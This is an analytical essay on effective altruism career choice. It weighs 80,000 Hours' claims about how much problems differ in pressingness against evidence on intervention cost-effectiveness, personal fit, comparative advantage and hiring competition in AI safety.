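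If cost-effectiveness is lognormal, with the medians and spreads Todd reports, a randomly chosen health intervention in poor countries is more cost-effective than a randomly chosen UK one about 86% of the time. A random education programme is more cost-effective than a random criminal justice programme only about 60% of the time. Random error inflates the measured spread within each field, so the true percentages are probably somewhat higher.

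Neither comparison reaches the 100-fold or 1,000-fold differences that 80,000 Hours claims. In a 2023 article, Todd says gaps that large are common even after allowing for regression to the mean.

Todd argues that the value of an intervention depends on both how well it works and which problem it addresses, so comparing across problems adds a source of variation that is missing within a single one. The US data fit this. The top 2.5% are 16 times the mean across all the social policies, compared with 6 times for education alone, though the smaller education sample may explain part of the difference.

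This shows that the total spread should grow when a comparison covers more problems, but not that the added spread is larger than the original spread. To support the second claim, Todd relies on estimates of scale, neglectedness and solvability. Much of the input to these estimates is judgement for problems such as AI risk and pandemics. The 100-fold figure is "based on our own moral views", according to 80,000 Hours' *Which global problems do you think are most pressing?*.

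Noisier estimates should also get a larger discount. Todd could check the discount for health interventions against what happened to malaria nets, but there is no similar check on an estimate that one problem is 1,000 times as pressing as another. The measured gaps of 25 and 4 aren't an upper limit, because both involve familiar problems with large budgets, and 80,000 Hours' claim is mostly about neglected ones.

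### Putting different problems on one scale

More recent work compares charities across several problems by their effect on happiness. Plant, McGuire and colleagues (2025), in *Giving to others*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report, collected 24 evaluations that use the WELLBY. One WELLBY is a one-point rise on a 0 to 10 scale of wellbeing, usually life satisfaction, for one person for one year. Some of their estimates are:

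| Programme | Where | Cost per WELLBY |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign against lead exposure | Ghana | $9 |
| Treating acute malnutrition | Poorer countries | $15 |
| Psychotherapy (Friendship Bench) | Zimbabwe | $21 |
| Cash transfers (GiveDirectly) | Poorer countries | $132 |
| Therapy (Walking with the Wounded) | UK | $1,675 |

The four programmes in poorer countries tackle quite different problems but differ only 14-fold, while the two therapy programmes differ about 80-fold. That 80-fold gap is a difference between interventions if mental health is treated as a single problem, but a difference between problems if rich and poor countries are separated, as 80,000 Hours does for health.

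Plant and McGuire's team say their sample isn't representative, and they took each evaluator's figures at face value. The estimate for Friendship Bench draws on 95 studies with over 35,000 participants, while the one for Walking with the Wounded draws on a single non-randomized study of 118 people. In summarizing the results, the Happier Lives Institute, where the team works, puts the advantage of its top five charities over typical UK ones at about 131-fold in one passage and about 1,000-fold in another.

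None of this covers animals or the risk of extinction. Davis writes in *Introducing Rethink Priorities' Cross-Cause Prioritization Series* that no group like GiveWell compares global health with animal welfare or AI risk, so people often choose between them by intuition. In May 2026 the research organisation Rethink Priorities launched a fund intended to improve on intuition. Its model compares grantmaking funds in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks under 14 sets of moral and empirical assumptions.

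Rethink Priorities objects to ranking whole problems first. It argues that donors pay for specific interventions, such as bed nets or biosecurity research, and never for "global health" in the abstract. Interventions within an area differ greatly in cost-effectiveness, risk and time horizon, and returns diminish for each one separately. A ranking of areas can therefore hide an excellent intervention in a weak area, or go out of date without anyone noticing. The organisation is also "highly skeptical" that any one area is clearly superior. A different objection is that problems can't be compared at all, so people should find the best charity for whatever cause they care about. A commenter on *Doing Prioritization Better* describes this as the usual attitude outside effective altruism.

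Comparing interventions directly would avoid the problem of drawing boundaries between areas, but it would still require judgement. In Rethink Priorities' model, giving almost any weight to effects more than 500 years away makes work on existential risk score far higher than it otherwise would. For now, the model compares funds rather than individual interventions, because the organisation can't yet assess many interventions itself. Rethink Priorities' case for spreading money across areas also applies less to careers. A donor can split a budget, and a fund with $200 million has to account for diminishing returns, but one person usually can't exhaust the good opportunities in any field over a working life.

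## Evidence about people: personal fit and comparative advantage

Because impact is a product of pressingness, contribution and fit, a person can compare two jobs without settling which factor matters most in general. Suppose problem A is more pressing than problem B. Working on B does more good if

> (contribution to B ÷ contribution to A) × (fit for B ÷ fit for A) > pressingness of A ÷ pressingness of B

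80,000 Hours and its critics can both accept this break-even test. They disagree about how large the two sides usually are.

### A senior post or a junior one

80,000 Hours advised one person to take a senior post in development policy over a junior one in technology policy. Its staff put technology policy at 10 to 100 times as pressing, but the person could contribute about 100 times as much in the senior post. If the gap in pressingness is 10-fold, the senior post does ten times as much good before accounting for personal fit. If the gap is 100-fold, the two posts tie, and fit favours development. The recommendation therefore holds across the staff's whole range.

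It is less secure over a whole career, because junior people get promoted. Suppose the person has 20 working years left and would need ten of them to become equally senior in technology policy. Staying in development gives 20 years at 100 units, or 2,000. Switching gives ten years at 1 and ten at 100, or 1,010. The advantage of staying falls from 100-fold to about 2-fold, so even a 10-fold gap in pressingness would favour switching. But a person with worse fit may never reach the senior post, and influence over AI policy in ten years' time may come too late. 80,000 Hours doesn't say what period its estimate covers.

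80,000 Hours suggests judging fit partly by a person's career capital. Career capital also determines how senior a job the person can get, so the same experience could be counted twice.

### How much people differ in the same job

80,000 Hours' framework for comparing problems lets people add up to 4 points for personal fit. Someone with no relevant skills or no motivation gets 0, a reasonable match gets 2, and a potential world leader in the field gets 4. The scale is logarithmic, so the difference between 0 and 4 is a factor of 100. But few people have to choose between a job where they would score 4 and one where they would score 0. A choice between 4 and 2 is more realistic, and there fit makes a 10-fold difference.

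80,000 Hours also says that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times as much impact as the median. The best evidence on this is *How much does performance differ between people?* (Daniel and Todd, 2021), a review of research on measures of performance from a day's sales to a lifetime's citations. In less complex jobs, such as cook or mail carrier, the top 1% of workers produce 3% to 3.7% of the output, or 3 to 3.7 times the average each. At the other extreme, about 1% of the founders in a sample from the start-up programme Y Combinator held 80% of the equity, or about 80 times the average each.

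These figures describe past results, but someone choosing a career needs a prediction. Luck inflates the spread, and markets can magnify small differences. Daniel and Todd found that the top 1% of bestselling authors stay on the *New York Times* list over 25 times longer than the median bestselling author, but a commenter on their review doubted that such authors are 25 times as talented. Readers may all buy the same book even if it is only slightly better than the others. Another commenter argued that even if the best scientist gets 1,000 more citations than a good one, the good one's work may be nearly as useful.

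But some large differences in output come from ability. If a project needs ten steps to go right, someone who gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 60% of projects, while someone who manages 85% finishes only 20%.

The evidence that people can predict who will do well is clearest in science. Past citations predict future citations and prizes, and scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, predict later publications. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) says that in fields like this, moving from the 80th percentile to the 90th or 95th could make a person's expected output several times higher. That would justify changing paths for a fairly small gain in fit.

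For most other work, Daniel and Todd found predictors of performance but couldn't tell how much predicted performance should differ between people. Their best guess was that large predictable differences are widespread in complex work whose results can scale, though they were slightly less confident of this after the review.

A person's estimate of their own fit should therefore shrink, as the estimates for health programmes did. If someone looks ten times better suited to one job than another, and such predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with results, the expected advantage is only about 1.8-fold. Estimates of how much more pressing one problem is than another should shrink too, and nobody knows which should shrink more. But a person can test their fit by doing the work for a year and asking colleagues how it is going, whereas they would learn very little from a year of work on AI risk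 about whether it is 100 times as pressing as global health.

### Choosing a skill before a problem

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, bases his career advice on this difference. His *My current impressions on career choice for longtermists* (2021) offers an alternative to 80,000 Hours' approach, though he notes that he had spent much less time on the subject than its staff. He suggests that people early in their careers pick an aptitude, such as managing projects, communicating ideas or working within a bureaucracy, and find out whether they can become very good at it. Someone who manages projects well at a technology company will still manage them well after moving to an AI lab. A plan to hold a particular job in 20 years will usually fail, because jobs appear and disappear and people change their minds about causes.

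In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, Karnofsky says that the predictable differences between causes or paths usually don't outweigh the differences in how good a person will be at the work. He then softens this to say that the two are at least competitive. He expects more impact from someone who excels in an unrelated job, and is ready to switch when needed, than from someone barely holding on to a coveted job in effective altruism.

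Karnofsky is advising people who already want to improve the long-run future, so he is mostly comparing options within that goal. His argument doesn't show that personal fit outweighs a 100-fold gap between AI risk and global health. It applies much better to a choice between AI and pandemics, which 80,000 Hours considers nearly tied. When advising on that choice, its staff already go by fit, and often encourage people with a background in biology to work on pandemics.

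Richard Ngo, in *The career and the community* (2019), also wants people to postpone direct work, but mainly to build career capital. Ngo guesses that a new graduate takes six months to two years to become a net benefit to an employer. Someone who first spends a few years in another field might be over ten times as valuable on returning, though Ngo calls this very uncertain. Ngo also worries that in a community where the most admired people work at a few organisations, young members will want to work there too, regardless of the written advice.

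Ngo argues that people who love their field do much better than those who care about it only as a means to an end. Ngo worked in AI safety and thought it very important, but would encourage most people to move into it only if they were fascinated by the subject or thought they could become fascinated. Ngo still takes impact into account, and tells people to look for fields where doing very well gives them a lot of leverage.

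In *Anonymous contributors answer*, 80,000 Hours published interviews with critics. One thought the details of a specific opportunity could matter as much as its cause area. Another complained that effective altruists seemed to recognise only about ten legitimate careers.

### Liking a subject and being good at it

The main reply is that people are poor judges of their own fit. Joris (2024), in *Personal fit is different from the thing that you already like*, describes meeting newcomers to effective altruism who planned to work on climate change or gender equality. They had studied the subject and felt motivated, so they concluded that their fit was excellent and this must be their highest-impact option. Joris thinks many of them overestimated their fit, underestimated the differences between causes, or cared more about one cause than about doing the most good. Joris suggests that people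 list high-impact options before asking which ones suit them.

Commenters pointed out that motivation and existing connections are part of fit, and that a climate campaigner who moves into AI safety without much enthusiasm has to compete with people who have expertise and enjoy the work. Another commenter noticed that when researchers already liked studying the insides of AI models, few people tell them to check whether they are fooling themselves. Arden, replying to Joris, agreed that motivation improves fit but thought it too quick to conclude that the fit is better than for other options, because many other factors matter and every problem area contains many different jobs.

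In its framework, 80,000 Hours adds that people underestimate how knowledgeable and enthusiastic they can become about a new problem. A single problem also needs many kinds of worker. One of the 80,000 Hours interviewees who wanted less emphasis on specific careers would still have started with causes, because making AI safe could require managers, writers, diplomats and security specialists as well as researchers. If that is right, people can often change problems and keep using the same skill, and the fit side of the break-even test stays close to 1.

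80,000 Hours has conceded part of the criticism. In a separate exchange with critics, Arden wrote that the organisation does emphasise personal fit but may not emphasise it enough. Arden added that it was reasonable to think 80,000 Hours leads at least some people to trade away too much fit.

### Career stories as evidence

80,000 Hours illustrates its advice with people who successfully switched to working on a different problem, such as Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind. Todd also describes Richard, who worked in international development policy and wasn't especially fond of animals. After learning about factory farming, Richard joined the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat and has helped to secure £27 million for these alternatives from the British government. Another example is Clíodhna, who moved from health policy to work on AI and health.

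These stories show that such moves are possible and that skills can transfer. Richard stayed in policy, and Clíodhna stayed in both policy and health. But the stories can't show how often a switch works. If 100 people had tried, 80,000 Hours could have picked the same three stories whether 60 had succeeded or only five. The stories also don't show what Richard would have achieved in development, or how much of the £27 million the Good Food Institute would have secured without him. A fair test would follow everyone who considered switching, including those who didn't switch and those who switched and failed.

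### Competition for jobs in AI safety

A person's fit for AI safety matters only if someone will employ them. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many research fellowships in the field accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet 2,000 to 2,500 fellows are expected to graduate in 2026. That is about twice the total workforce McAleese counted in 2025.

In late 2025 MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It found that a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones made organisations extremely selective and kept promising candidates out. It also found that AI automation was raising the standard people had to meet. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* thought applicants might collectively spend thousands of hours applying for a single job. In the discussion of *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning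 into AI safety in 2026* (2026), one participant wished for openings that didn't require moving away for months.

AI safety organisations still want more people. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, reports that leaders of these organisations could name several programmes where applicants might build the skills they needed. The theoretical argument estimates the value of "one extra person", but that value must vary enormously, because an experienced researcher who can supervise five others eases the shortage of supervisors, while a graduate who needs supervision adds to it.

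A low acceptance rate is a weak argument against trying. Suppose AI work does 10 times as much good as a person's alternative, and the person has 30 working years left and would spend one of them applying. If a year of the alternative does 1 unit of good, a 10% chance of success gives an expected total of 29 × (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 1), or about 55 units, compared with 30 for never applying. Applying would have the lower expected total only if the chance of success were below about 0.4%.

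That calculation assumes nobody else would have filled the job. If the next applicant would have done it 90% as well, the person who gets it adds only a tenth of the job's value, and the 10-fold advantage disappears. Ngo raises the same doubt by asking how much worse the sixth-best applicant to a top organisation is than the fifth. However, the rejected applicant will do something else, which may also be valuable. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* therefore recommends asking hiring managers how good the other candidates are and what they would do if they didn't get the job.

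### Comparative advantage

Fit compares a person with others likely to take the same job. Comparative advantage also takes account of what those others could do instead. The two can point to different jobs, as in an example from 80,000 Hours with two people and two roles:

| Person | Impact in research | Impact in outreach |
|---|---|---|
| Carlie | 2 | 7 |
| Dave | 1 | 4 |

If outreach has room for both Carlie and Dave, both should do it, for a total of 11. If each role needs only one person, the total is 8 with Carlie in outreach and Dave in research, and 6 if they swap roles. Dave should therefore do research, although he is worse at it than at outreach. His fit is also worse there, since he is half as productive as Carlie in research and 57% as productive in outreach. He has the comparative advantage in research because he gives up 3 units by moving there from outreach, while Carlie would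 give up 5.

The result depends on Carlie and Dave responding to each other. If Dave insists on outreach, Carlie should do research, because a second outreach worker adds nothing. It also depends on there being few places. A critic commenting on *Comparative advantage in the talent market* observed that in a large community the hundredth operations worker is nearly as useful as the ninety-ninth, so people can usually do whatever has the most impact considered on its own. *Comparative advantage does not mean doing the thing you're best at* warns that the idea misleads people more often than it helps, because they forget to consider the demand for each role.

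The post that critic was answering, D_M_x's *Comparative advantage in the talent market* (2018), applies comparative advantage to whole problems. It argues that effective altruists should work on the cause that fits them best, even if they don't find it compelling. In its example, Allison cares most about animal suffering but has a PhD in machine learning, while Bettina cares most about AI but has been a farm animal activist. If they swap causes, each gets a better-qualified person working on the problem she cares about.

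Some assumed numbers show why the swap is hard to arrange. Say each thinks her favourite cause is 10 times as pressing as the other's, and each is 5 times as good at the cause she likes less. By the break-even test both should stay with their favourites, because 5 is less than 10. This is how much good Allison thinks the two of them do together:

| | Bettina works on AI | Bettina works on animals |
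|---|---|---|
| Allison works on animals | 11 | 60 |
| Allison works on AI | 6 | 55 |

Bettina's view is the reverse. Each values the swap at 55 and following their own rankings at 11, so both prefer the swap. But whatever Bettina does, Allison gains 5 by working on animals, so each is tempted to stay with her preferred cause while the other switches. This is a prisoner's dilemma. D_M_x recognises the problem and suggests that the community praise people who work outside their favourite cause, or find donors who will give to the cause that someone leaves.

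Commenters on *Comparative advantage in the talent market* added that careers are hard to trade because they are hard to reverse. Someone who stops eating meat in exchange for another person's donations can start again if the donations stop, but Allison can't easily recover five years spent on AI. One commenter, who worked on pandemics but ranked AI higher, thought swaps would be easier between two causes that both parties consider very important. That makes sense, because if Allison thought animals were 1,000 times as pressing, she would still welcome a reliable swap, but she would lose almost everything she hoped to achieve if the other person let her down.

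### Spreading a community over problems

80,000 Hours wants the effective altruism community to have roughly 50% of its people working on the top problems, 30% on secondary ones, and 20% spread over 30 or more others. It gives several reasons for this. Each field has a few especially good opportunities a year, and somebody needs to be there to take them. People who work on a neglected problem may discover that it should rank higher, and their expertise lets the community move quickly if priorities change. They also meet newcomers who might help elsewhere.

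On this plan, half the community should not work on the top problems, and readers can't tell from the ranking which half to join. That depends on their strengths and on where the community is short of people. Shortages also change, so someone who trains for today's shortage may arrive after others have filled it. A commenter on D_M_x's post recalled that the community had wanted web developers, then AI strategy researchers, then operations staff, all by 2018.

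If the community ever divided its people ideally among problems, one more person of average fit would do about as much good on any of them, since otherwise moving people would do more good. Who worked on which problem would then depend on fit. The 100-fold gaps between problems imply that the current division is far from ideal, and they should narrow as people follow the advice.

Readers with no ties to the community can't count on anyone adjusting to their choices. 80,000 Hours advises them to ignore comparative advantage and take whichever job does the most good given what everyone else is already doing, which means applying the break-even test again.
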